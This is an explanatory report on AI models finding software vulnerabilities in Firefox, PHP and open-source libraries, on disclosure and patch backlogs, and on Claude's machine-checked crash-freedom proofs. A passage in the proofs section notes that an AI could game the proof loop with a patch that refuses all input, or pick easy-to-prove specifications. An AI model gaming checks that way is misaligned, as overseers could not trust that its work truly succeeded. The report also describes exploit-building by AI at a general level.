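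The evidence on overlap comes mainly from OpenAI. In November it reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), the model also identified 30 known issues that were more severe than earlier reports had said, so it did find some of the same flaws as earlier searches. But the 30 exclude known issues whose rating did not change, as well as the hundreds that Mozilla had already removed from the code. A fair test would be to run GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox 149, the last major version before the big batch of fixes, and count how many of the 271 it finds. The source code is public, so anyone with access to the model could do this.

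Mozilla's staff reported 102 of the 167 flaws listed for Firefox 159, OpenAI reported 41 and independent researchers reported 24. Mozilla's staff also reported 12 of the 13 flaws that allowed an escape from the sandbox, while OpenAI reported none. The searchers seem to have looked in different places, which usually means that each would find more by looking where the others had.

### Later models, visible fixes and new code

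The 81 Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found are the best evidence against Mozilla's hopes. Brian Grinstead, a senior Firefox engineer, says in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) that the model found them after Firefox had been hardened with "multiple generations of frontier models". Mozilla had written in May that it had not found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Newer models also keep getting better at attacking. In September Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed another of its recent models, Opus 5, on the Firefox 147 test.

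Supporters of the exhaustion argument can answer that 81 is less than half of the 180 high-severity flaws that Mythos Preview found, and that OpenAI sent the 81 to Mozilla with proposed patches. Later models may keep finding flaws without harming anyone, as long as defenders get each model first. Ajit Varma, who runs Firefox, roughly agrees. He thinks AI is moving just fast enough for his team to fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

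For that to be right, attackers using models they can already get must find little. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested this with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download. Given only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, GLM 5.3 built working attacks, including sandbox escapes, on six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* reports that each attack took between 12 and 48 hours and that some trials cost about $1,000. The tests were run in a laboratory under prepared conditions, and no users were attacked. Still, GLM 5.3 could break into Firefox months after Mythos Preview had searched it for bugs.

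Most of GLM 5.3's advantage probably came from Mozilla's fixes. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix during the patch gap, the time before users have installed it. This is a problem for defenders trying to find and fix every bug, because the hundreds of fixes that make the next version safer also reveal hundreds of weaknesses in the current one. The attacks also used one previously unknown flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159.

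Mozilla has shortened the time between releases since September. On 29 October it also announced that it would try not to publish fixes for different layers of defence at the same time, as Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. An attacker who works out a way into the page's process from one fix would then have fewer clues for escaping the sandbox. This should make attacks harder, but the benefit depends on users installing updates quickly.

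Fixing so many flaws also takes a lot of engineering time. Firefox now devotes 27% of its engineering effort to security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). Google's Chrome fixed a record 429 flaws in June. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the growing number of AI-discovered flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly. Unlike Mozilla and Google, many smaller projects can't pay engineers to do the work, and Anthropic's own disclosure record shows how far behind they are.

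Even a defender who could find everything would have to keep searching, because developers keep writing new code. Suppose they add a exploitable flaws each month, and a monthly search removes a fraction f of all the flaws present. The number left after each search settles at

    a × (1 − f) ÷ f

With ten new flaws a month and a search that finds 90%, about 1.1 are always left, and an attacker with a 20% chance of finding each one in a month has a 22% chance of finding at least one. If the months are independent, the attacker is about 95% likely to succeed at least once in a year. With a search that finds half, ten are always left, and the attacker's monthly chance is 89%. Mozilla plans to have models check each change before it goes into the browser, which would reduce the number of new flaws as well as raise the share found. It also acknowledges a risk that AI-written code could become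 too complex for people to understand, so that flaws get harder to find as fast as the tools improve. Like Mozilla, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to win in the long run because they can fix flaws before releasing the code, but they call the transition "fraught".

The searches have been least useful for showing that bugs are gone. Of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159, 97 were use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed, including 77 of the 108 that Mozilla rated high severity. A proof of memory safety would rule out the whole class. Mozilla has had some success with an easier version of the same idea. After outside researchers repeatedly escaped the sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's most privileged process, Mozilla changed the design so that those objects were frozen by default. It later found in the logs of its AI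 searches that the models had tried that route many times and failed.

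## Anthropic's disclosure record: bugs found faster than they are fixed

Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers rather than paid staff like Mozilla's. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which lets organisations responsible for important software search their own code with Mythos Preview. It started with about 50 partners and added roughly 150 in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Other people have to fix the flaws those scans find, so the results show how long it takes to patch a flaw after an AI system finds it.

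### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The table gives the counts for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
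| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Known to be patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

The six firms that Anthropic hired have reviewed about one candidate in six. Anthropic sent 3,225 candidates straight to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. If the two groups do not overlap, about 28,400 candidates, three quarters of the total, have been neither reviewed nor reported. Most of these are probably real bugs, given how many of the reviewed ones were. But Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, so the rate among the rest could be different.

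The firms' verdict is also weaker than it sounds, since they count a finding as real if the bug exists, even if the maintainers already knew about it or will decline to fix it because attackers can't normally reach the code. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, writes that Mythos reported five findings in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, judged three to be false alarms and one to be a harmless bug, which left one vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, and Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data.

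Firms had confirmed 6,009 bugs as real, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers, which leaves up to 4,147 confirmed but unreported. The other 3,225 of the 5,087 reports sent to maintainers described bugs that no firm had checked. Maintainers will already have known about some of the unreported bugs, and Anthropic attributes the rest of the backlog to limited capacity. Delay also wastes work. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had fixed a flaw before Anthropic told them about it.

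The patch count could be too low or too high. Maintainers often fix bugs without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for these fixes and will miss some. But in early September the dashboard showed 421 patches, while Anthropic's ledger of individual findings marked only 202 as fixed. The dashboard's 733 public identifiers don't show how many bugs are patched, because maintainers can issue one before a patch exists. Identifiers and advisories also don't always match findings one to one. One flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, has two identifiers in the public vulnerability catalogue, and one FreeRDP advisory covers three findings. Even if the true number of patches were double the 629 that Anthropic knows of, three quarters of the reported bugs would still be open.

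Severity ratings depend on who assigns them. The firms gave the same rating as Claude for 88% of the 1,868 ledger findings they had reviewed, but agreed with only 170 of its 302 "critical" ratings. Maintainers rated findings as less severe than Claude did. Garrity reports that, of the findings both had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Anthropic attributes the difference to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude does not have. That is plausible, and it is also a reason to trust the maintainers' figure more, since they know how people use the code.

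The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the whole record. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The ledger partly addresses his complaint about trust. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short string computed from the details, and releases the details once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered the finding since publishing the hash. The hash can't show that the bug matters or that it was new.

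### Whether the gap has narrowed since May

Anthropic published its first counts on 22 May, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of them cannot be compared directly with the November counts, because the May figures for reviews and patches cover only flaws rated high or critical. In May maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such flaws reported to them, or 14%. In November they had patched 12% of reported flaws of all severities.

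The total number of candidates, which can be compared across updates, rose from 23,019 in May to 26,153 in early September and 37,966 in November. In the roughly eight weeks between the last two updates, the models added 11,813 candidates, while maintainers released 208 patches that Anthropic knows of, bringing the total from 421 to 629. The share of candidates with a known patch rose only from 1.6% to 1.7%.

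This makes maintainers look slower than they are, because many of the reports are recent. Based on Garrity's September figures, about 2,300 flaws had been reported by then, so more than half of November's 5,087 reports were probably less than two months old. If all 629 patches were for the older reports, maintainers had fixed about 27% of those. But at the recent pace of about 26 known patches a week, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws that were still open would take more than three years, even if Claude found no more.

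### Triage, maintainers and automated patches

In triage, a reviewer reproduces each candidate bug, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic calls this the rate-limiting step, but the 4,147 confirmed but unreported bugs suggest that fixing is now at least as slow. Maintainers have to understand the report, design a fix that breaks nothing else and release it. Several told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. More reviewers would therefore mostly lengthen the maintainers' queue.

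Anthropic reported that high and critical bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. That average can only include bugs that maintainers had already fixed, and 455 of the 530 were still open at the time, so it is a poor guide to how long patches take for hard cases or for projects with nobody free to work on them.

False reports use up the same time as real ones. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes how curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, in January 2026 to reduce the burden of checking poor reports. It also cites a proposal by the developers of OpenSC, a smart card library, to replace a standard C function partly because it kept attracting automated complaints. One observer thought the aim was to reduce these complaints, and doubted that the developers believed the change made the library much safer.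 SRLabs makes its money from audits led by human experts, but Stenberg and other maintainers describe the same problem.

One remedy is to have the AI write the patch as well. Businesses that used Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. That is more than three times the number of known open-source patches by November. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually need volunteers and coordinated disclosure. If so, writing the fix is no longer the slow part. However, Anthropic sells the product, and it did not say how serious the flaws were or whether the fixes held up. Volunteers still have to decide whether an AI-written patch is right, and SRLabs warns that unreliable patches would give experts even more to check.

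### PHP's emergency update

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. About 69% of websites whose server language can be identified use it, according to W3Techs figures cited in Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*. The PHP Foundation had known about a weakness in PHP's core since 2024 but had found neither a fix nor a way to exploit it. At the foundation's request, the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) dates the first working route to an attack to 11 August, 12 days later.

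AI did a large part of this work, but people contributed too. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI credits Calif with finding a critical flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and the security company Wiz with finding both flaws independently. According to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026), Wiz used models from Google and OpenAI to study the failures, build exploits and test patches. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that the old bug had been left alone because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one." The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026) cites WIRED's account that Calif combined AI tools with human expertise.

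Both flaws are memory errors. In one, PHP runs out of memory while handling a request, and its clean-up code then treats half-built data as valid. In the other, a fatal error leaves PHP holding a reference to memory it has already released, and a later visitor's request can then corrupt that memory. Under some conditions, an attacker could use either flaw to run code on the server without logging in. A proof of memory safety would have ruled out both, provided it covered what happens when memory runs out.

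The fix required major changes to PHP's core and took ten weeks from Calif's discovery. AI models helped by searching the draft patches for ways around them. OpenAI and the maintainers also gave companies such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, early notice to prepare defences. The full release was planned for 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th and the maintainers moved it to the 21st. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) reports that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the installable packages.

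*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. That is probably true, but the lead was gone by the time the patch was released. *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amazon's sensors detected an attempted exploit on 17 October, four days before the patch. Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked, or how the attackers knew. Once the flaws were public, Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in 45 minutes and later millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution.

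Known break-ins were rare. The PHP Foundation had seen none when WIRED reported on 24 October. Hacktron mentions successful attacks on one researcher's decoy servers, but no convincing evidence of attacks at scale. By 26 October CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had not added either flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. But Amazon said the flaw was "being broadly exploited in the wild", which may refer to attempts.

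Hacktron thinks part of the explanation is that an attacker has to adapt the exploit to each target. It gave five AI models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 took about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol just over six. GLM 5.3, the best of the three freely downloadable models, could run code locally but had not broken into the remote server after more than 20 hours. This was a small test by a company that works on AI hacking, and the ranking may not last, since GLM 5.3 had managed working attacks on recent versions of Firefox.

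### Days to attack, weeks to update

Attackers used to give defenders more time. In 2017 the WannaCry worm infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers about two months after Microsoft released a patch that would have stopped it. In early March that year, the US credit agency Equifax received a warning about a flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building websites. It patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application, and attackers got in on 13 May. They took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed on 30 July. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) uses both cases to show how late patches lead to disasters.

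A researcher at Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way for any visitor to take over a standard WordPress site. The search cost $25, according to the company's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* (2026) dates the company's advisory to 17 July 2026. Searchlight Cyber withheld the details over the weekend so that site owners could update, but Calif and Hacktron both rebuilt the whole attack in that time. Within about four days of the advisory, CyberInsider reported that criminals were using the attack.

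These are famous cases, so they say more about what can happen than about the average flaw. They do show why the same update habits have become riskier. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines install an update every 14 days. Then

    share still exposed after t days = (1/2)^(t ÷ 14)

About 5% of machines are exposed to an attack that arrives after 60 days, compared with 82% for one that arrives after four days and 95% for one that arrives the next day. Even if defenders have not slowed down, about 16 times as many machines are exposed to a four-day attack as to a two-month one.

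Many organisations are slower than this example. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and some of those may not follow it. Some PHP users had no patch to install, because the project no longer supports version 8.1 or anything older. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the project's advice to upgrade or ask a supplier for a fix. Cybersecurity agencies told organisations that could not patch immediately to consider taking their systems offline, which a hospital or a shop may be unable to do.

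### Organisations that were not worth attacking

Murphy and Stone call such organisations "trailing-edge" because they rely on old software, employ few security staff and depend on particular people remembering to act. Years before the breach, Equifax's own audit had recommended automated patching and a full inventory of its systems. Equifax was a large company with an executive in charge of security, but it missed the deadlines it had set for both.

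Most trailing-edge organisations have escaped serious harm because, Murphy and Stone argue, attacking them has not been profitable. An attack is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the expected takings exceeds the cost. If a criminal has a 10% chance of extracting $5,000 from a small firm, the attack is worth $500 to him. That would not cover two days of a skilled hacker's time, but it would cover an AI that can do the work for $50. Murphy and Stone add that AI lets untrained people attack, hides the habits that investigators use to identify culprits, and shortens the time from a published flaw to a working exploit. In their view, the general debate over whether AI favours attack or defence leaves out these firms, because it is based on the assumption that defenders respond to new threats by investing.

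October's PHP flaws are an early test of this argument, and the result is mixed. There were enormous numbers of attempts, as expected, but not of known break-ins. Hacktron suggests this is because stolen data is hard to sell, prison is a real risk, and the best models are hard for criminals to use freely. In Murphy and Stone's account, the first two limits already protect weak firms. The third depends on how long freely available models lag behind the best ones. The evidence also covers only five days, and some break-ins may not have been discovered yet, since Equifax took eleven weeks to notice its breach.

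Weak firms also get some protection from companies they depend on. Cloudflare switched on filters against the PHP attacks about nine hours before the public announcement, including for non-paying customers. The filters detect known forms of attack, which gives firms time to fix the flaw but doesn't remove it. OpenAI, which expects such findings to "increase sharply", has proposed a standard process for early warnings and asked for views on going further. According to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), OpenAI imagines permanently scanning the whole internet and either alerting owners or patching their systems. That would reach organisations that never install anything, but someone would need the authority to change other people's computers, and bad patches would spread as fast as good ones.

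### Why proofs wait in the same queue

If an AI proves that a library already in use has no memory errors, its users do not immediately become safer, because the library was already free of such errors. Defenders can stop looking for them there and can use the proof to help keep future versions clean. Users become safer only if the code changes, either to fix a bug found during the proof attempt or to let the proof go through. Like any other patch, that change has to wait for maintainers to release it and users to install it.

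Some of the delays in Anthropic's record would still shrink. A finished proof doesn't need a security firm to confirm it, although people must still review specifications and look into failed attempts. Fixing a whole class of flaws at once would save more time. Two days after PHP's emergency release, the project announced a related flaw that affected fully patched servers, so their owners had to update again. If the developers had used a proof to find and fix all the related errors before the first release, one update would have been enough. Owners of sites on PHP 8.1 would still have had to move to a newer version to benefit.

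## Claude and Theorem: machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries

On 22 October 2026, the day after PHP's emergency release, Anthropic announced that Claude had ruled out crashes and memory errors in parts of 123 open-source libraries. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests how dangerous its models could be, worked with Theorem, a program verification company. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed important open-source projects around the clock since 2016. EconoTimes reports that the work took a few weeks and that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test hands data to a library. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026).

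Together the proofs are about 900 times as long as seL4's first proof, but they establish only crash freedom, not functional correctness as seL4's does. However, the seL4 team designed its kernel to be provable, while the developers of these libraries didn't plan for proofs.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

The need to write specifications is one reason why, according to Metz, verifying software is harder than verifying mathematics. Anthropic avoided most of that work by reusing fuzz tests that the libraries' developers had already written. For the chat function with the 16-bit rollover, the harness might be:

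    harness(data, size):
        if size > 65535, return
        store_message(data, size)
        return

Every run of the fuzzer tests the same statement, that the program exits normally, on a different input. Replacing the particular input with a variable produces a theorem:

    fuzz test:  the program exits normally on x₁, on x₂, on x₃, ...
    theorem:    for every input x under 64 MB, the program exits normally on x

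The conversion from test to specification was automatic, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The theorem covers far more inputs than testing could. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, while a fuzzer trying 10,000 inputs a second for ten years would test about three trillion, a 13-digit number.

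The theorem is false for the original chat function. The eight message lengths that overflow the buffer are all far below 64 MB, so anyone trying to prove the theorem has to deal with them.

Reusing tests also limits cheating. An AI that writes its own specification can choose one that is easy to prove, but here the developers had decided what counts as a failure before Claude started. However, the theorem also reflects every choice the test's author made, including careless ones.

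Theorem's earlier *lf-lean* describes rocq-dove, a tool that takes a program written for the Rocq proof assistant and generates a theorem that any valid translation into Lean has to satisfy. It then grades the translations and proofs that AI models write. The specification in that project came from the original program, whereas in this one it comes from the fuzz test. Nobody has to write a specification by hand for each program, so the number of specialists no longer limits the number of programs. Theorem argues that this will work for large codebases too, because many new features are mostly rearrangements of existing ones, and their specifications follow from the old ones. That is convincing for translating or cleaning up old code, but less so for a feature that does something new, since the old code doesn't specify what the new code should do.

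### Why the proofs are about machine code

Claude's proofs are about the compiled program's instructions for RISC-V, an open processor design. This is an unusual choice because machine code has no variable names or types and is much longer than the source code.

One reason to verify compiled code rather than source code is that C is hard to reason about exactly. The C standard leaves the result of many operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. Compilers may assume that these operations never happen, and sometimes delete a safety check on that basis. A proof about the source would need a mathematical account of all this, and would apply to the compiled program only if the compiler followed that account. Processor instructions have much more definite meanings. One account of the processor also covers programs in C, C++ and any other language that compiles to it,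 including languages like COBOL that have no complete account of their own. RISC-V suits the purpose because its base set has only about 50 instructions, while the x86 processors in most laptops and servers have well over a thousand.

The alternative is to prove the compiler correct once and then prove properties of the source code. CompCert, the compiler that did so well in Csmith's tests, made this possible for C, and *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* counts it among the first major successes of large-scale verification. Proofs about source code are shorter, people can read them, and they stay valid when someone recompiles the program. But developers would have to switch to CompCert, and nearly all of them use GCC or Clang. Proofs about machine code work with any compiler but apply only to the one compiled file.

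### How to model a processor and a Linux process

Proving something about a running program requires a mathematical description of what running means. In such a model, the machine's state consists of the contents of the registers (32 small storage slots inside the processor), the contents of memory, and the address of the next instruction. Each instruction is a rule for getting from one state to the next. For example, `addi t0, a1, 8` puts the value of register a1 plus 8 into register t0, moves on to the next instruction, and leaves everything else unchanged.

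A program also asks the operating system to do things, such as read a file, and the processor's rules don't cover what happens then. The model therefore has to include Linux too, with a rule for each request the program might make, and each rule has to allow every answer Linux might give. If Linux can return fewer bytes than a program asked for but the model assumes it never does, the program could still crash on a real computer despite a proof that is valid in the model.

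According to EconoTimes, the rest of the model is that each program has a fixed memory budget and runs in a single thread, so it does one thing at a time. Each program is also statically linked, which means that all the library code it uses is inside one file. Without static linking, the program would load parts of the C standard library when it starts, and the proof would have to assume that those parts work.

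Memory errors are harder to detect in machine code. The processor usually allows a program to write one byte past the end of a buffer, because the memory there belongs to the same program. A theorem that excluded only crashes would miss the most dangerous overflows, which change neighbouring data without causing a crash. Anthropic's definition of a normal exit also excludes memory errors. Developers who fuzz a library often compile it with AddressSanitizer, which adds instructions that check each memory access and stop the program at a bad one. A proof can rely on similar checks, or its specification can state which addresses each part of the program may access.

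Rocq then checks that the proof establishes the theorem about this compiled file in this model. It cannot check that the model matches real RISC-V chips or the real Linux kernel. People have to examine the model and the 239 specifications, but nobody has to read the 180 million lines of proof.

### Proving, getting stuck and patching

The chat function shows how a proof attempt exposes a bug. Suppose register a1 holds the message length n. The faulty check then compiles to something like this:

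| Instruction | Effect | Known afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `addi t0, a1, 8` | add 8 to n | t0 = n + 8 |
| `slli t0, t0, 48` | shift left, which discards all but the lowest 16 bits | t0 = ((n + 8) mod 65,536) × 2⁴⁸ |
| `srli t0, t0, 48` | shift back | t0 = (n + 8) mod 65,536 |
| `li t1, 64` | load 64 | t1 = 64 |
| `bltu t1, t0, refuse` | go to the refusal code if 64 < t0 | otherwise (n + 8) mod 65,536 ≤ 64 |

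A loop then copies the message. To prove the loop is safe, Claude would need an invariant, for example that after i passes, the program has written exactly i bytes after the time stamp and i ≤ n. With this invariant, every write is inside the buffer as long as n + 8 ≤ 64. But the last row of the table gives only the remainder of n + 8, so the proof stops there.

A reviewer could easily overlook the faulty declaration in the source code. In machine code, it becomes two shift instructions in the middle of the calculation, and any proof must account for what they do.

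Claude would then patch the check, recompile the program and start a proof about the new file. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the model fixed the bugs it found itself and wrote new proofs for the repaired programs. Some attempts produced neither a proof nor a repaired program that Claude could prove. Anthropic has published the specifications of the targets Claude could not prove. Those programs may contain bugs or may have been too hard to prove.

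This loop can reward an AI model for a patch that breaks the library. For example, a patch that makes the chat function refuse all messages would satisfy the theorem as well as the correct one. Where Claude wrote both the patch and the proof, Rocq's approval shows only that the patch removed the crash, not that the library still works. The developers' ordinary tests should catch crude patches like this, but a person still needs to review subtler ones.

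### The bugs that years of fuzzing had missed

OpenNET reports hundreds of previously unnoticed bugs. Even 200 would average more than one per library, in code that fuzzers had been running for years. РБК-Украина lists several that show why fuzzers have trouble finding such bugs.

One was a counter that could drop below zero while a program decompressed a file. This is the chat function's rollover in reverse. Subtracting 1 from 0 gives the largest value the counter can hold, which is 4,294,967,295 for a 32-bit counter. If the counter tracks the space left in a buffer, the program then acts as if four gigabytes were free and writes past the end. A fuzzer finds such a bug only if it generates a file that brings the counter to exactly zero just before another subtraction.

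Another bug was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. LibFuzzer, a standard fuzzer, stops by default when a program uses more than 2 GB, and most inputs it generates are far smaller than 64 MB because large ones take much longer to run. A third made a program read outside the permitted range, but only after a certain sequence of operations on open files. Finding it required a model of Linux as well as of the processor.

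A fourth bug was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. OpenNET lists it as CVE-2026-56132 and describes it as a buffer overflow that certain inputs trigger. It looks like the most useful bug on the list to an attacker, because many programs use libexpat to read files from strangers. The image decoder's bug may matter less, since a service that rejects large uploads would never trigger it.

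The last bug on the list doesn't fit the pattern, because it let a user get around a limit on how much a program downloads. Downloading too much is not a crash, so a theorem about crash freedom would hold whether or not the limit worked. Claude probably noticed this bug while reading the code for a proof.

Press accounts also describe a test in which fuzzing missed five of seven planted bugs. That fits the other evidence but adds little to it. With only seven bugs, the true miss rate could be from about 30% to 96%, and the result depends heavily on who chose the bugs and how long the fuzzer ran.

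Claude might have found many of these bugs just by reading the code. Anthropic's other scans produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws without any proofs, so the number of bugs alone doesn't show that proving helps. Better evidence comes from Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain and has used AI agents to prove properties of its C++ code. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) quotes the company as saying that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary review, then found them when asked to construct a Rocq proof. Proving something about a function requires justifying every step, including those a reviewer could skim.

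The company's comparison doesn't account for the fact that a proof attempt takes far more computing than a review. A model might find just as many bugs if it could spend the same effort on reading. In Anthropic's test on 21 old logic bugs, agentic code review did better than informal proofs when the models had to work out the rules for themselves, finding 11 bugs to the proofs' eight, Help Net Security reports. A fair test would give both methods the same number of tokens on the same libraries.

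### Why 391 lines of C need 630,000 lines of proof

The project's best-known example is cJSON, a small C library that reads JSON, a common text format for exchanging data. Its parser reportedly has 391 lines of C and the proof has about 630,000 lines, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. That is about 70 times the ratio for seL4.

The most obvious reason the proof is so long is that it covers individual machine instructions. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled file of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Even for the `addi` instruction in the table, the prover has to establish that the result fits in a 64-bit register, that the other registers keep their values, that memory is unchanged, and that everything known earlier about the message and the buffer is still true. A person writing the proof on paper would skip all but the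 first.

The other reason is that Claude's proof had to cover more than cJSON. If the compiled file has about 18,000 instructions, that is 46 for each line of the parser. A line of C typically compiles to perhaps ten, so the parser would account for about 4,000. The remaining 14,000 or so would come mostly from the C standard library, whose code for allocating memory and converting numbers to and from text is long and intricate. Because the file is statically linked, the proof also has to cover any library code the test can reach.

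Some of the difficulty comes from the parser itself. JSON allows lists inside lists, and cJSON's parser calls itself again for each opening bracket. Each call stores data on the stack, the memory a program uses to track where it was. A 64 MB input could contain 64 million opening brackets, which at 100 bytes per call would need more than 6 GB of stack. cJSON avoids this by stopping after 1,000 levels by default. Claude therefore has to prove that the depth counter is correct at every call, that no path through the parser skips the check, and that 1,000 levels fit on the stack. A fuzzer can test this with a few deeply nested inputs and will probably never find a problem. To prove it, Claude has to find a statement about the counter, the stack and the half-built list that is true at every depth.

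Rocq checks every line equally strictly, so the proof's length does not make it less reliable. AI models are also under little pressure to write short proofs, and a human expert would surely have written a shorter one. But longer proofs take more computing to check. A new version of the compiler may also put values in different registers and change thousands of instructions even if nobody edits the source, which could break a proof about the compiled code but not one about the C code.

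### What the proofs cost

Until now, the main expense was expert time. In July 2025, engineers at Category Labs took four person-weeks to prove by hand in Rocq that any transaction their system accepts can pay its fees. The company has since written that it wouldn't be surprised if AI agents could now do more than 95% of that proof. If that is right, the experts' share falls from about 20 working days to one, but the company was guessing and had not repeated the proof to check.

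With AI, most of the cost is for tokens, the chunks of about four characters that models read and write. Suppose an average line of proof takes ten tokens and a million tokens cost $25. Writing out 180 million lines once would then cost about $45,000, or $190 for each of the 239 entry points. Claude must have written much more than that, because it also had to think, try things that failed and start again after each patch. If it used 100 tokens for each one in the finished proofs, the total would be $4.5 million, or about $19,000 per entry point. The total could also be lower, since a short script can generate thousands of repetitive lines.

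Even the higher estimate is close to the $4 million that seL4's 20 person-years would cost at $200,000 a year. The comparison makes Claude look better than it should in one way, because its theorems are much weaker than seL4's. But the money would have paid for proofs for 123 libraries instead of one kernel, within a few weeks.

Claude Opus 5.5 reportedly used fewer tokens per proof than its predecessor, Opus 5. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the size of any further drop depends partly on how well people can reuse proofs. РБК-Украина reports that Anthropic expects better models and proof reuse to make verifying critical components substantially cheaper. Reuse should help most with statically linked programs, since hundreds of them contain the same code for copying memory. If the compiler produces identical instructions for that code, Claude only has to verify it once.

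### What the theorems leave out

The proofs apply to RISC-V files that almost nobody uses. Phones run on Arm processors, and most servers on x86 or Arm, so users run different machine code compiled from the same source. A bug in one version is usually in the other too, which is why the patches help everyone, but some bugs appear in only one version. In C, a `char` is a one-byte value, and compilers normally treat it as a number from 0 to 255 on RISC-V and from −128 to 127 on x86. Suppose a library uses a byte from the input to look something up in a table with 256 entries. If the byte is 200, the program reads entry 200 on RISC-V, which is inside the table. On x86 the same byte means −56, so the program reads memory before the start of the table. A correct proof for RISC-V would not detect this bug, because it exists only in the x86 version. Claude could do much of the work of modeling x86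 or Arm and proving the programs again, but those models would be larger and harder to check.

The theorem for each entry point also covers only what its harness runs. The public fuzz test for cJSON returns immediately unless the last byte of the input is zero, because the function it calls expects zero-terminated text. For inputs that don't end in zero, the theorem is true only because the parser never runs, so the proof doesn't protect an application that omits the final zero. The harness also calls only some of the library's functions, in a fixed order, and an application may call others or use a different order.

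A harness that handles one input and exits cannot reveal problems that build up over time. One of October's PHP flaws did its damage only when a later visitor's request arrived, so a server with that flaw could still satisfy a theorem about single requests. Developers can write a harness that splits its input into several requests and handles them in turn, so that the theorem covers sequences of requests. Every improvement to a fuzz test therefore also strengthens the specification.

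The project models only a single thread, so its proofs don't cover another large group of flaws. When two threads share memory, the result can depend on which one reaches it first, and even two threads of ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Web servers and browsers depend on many threads. Provers have methods for reasoning about shared memory without listing every order, but they are harder to use than those for a single thread.

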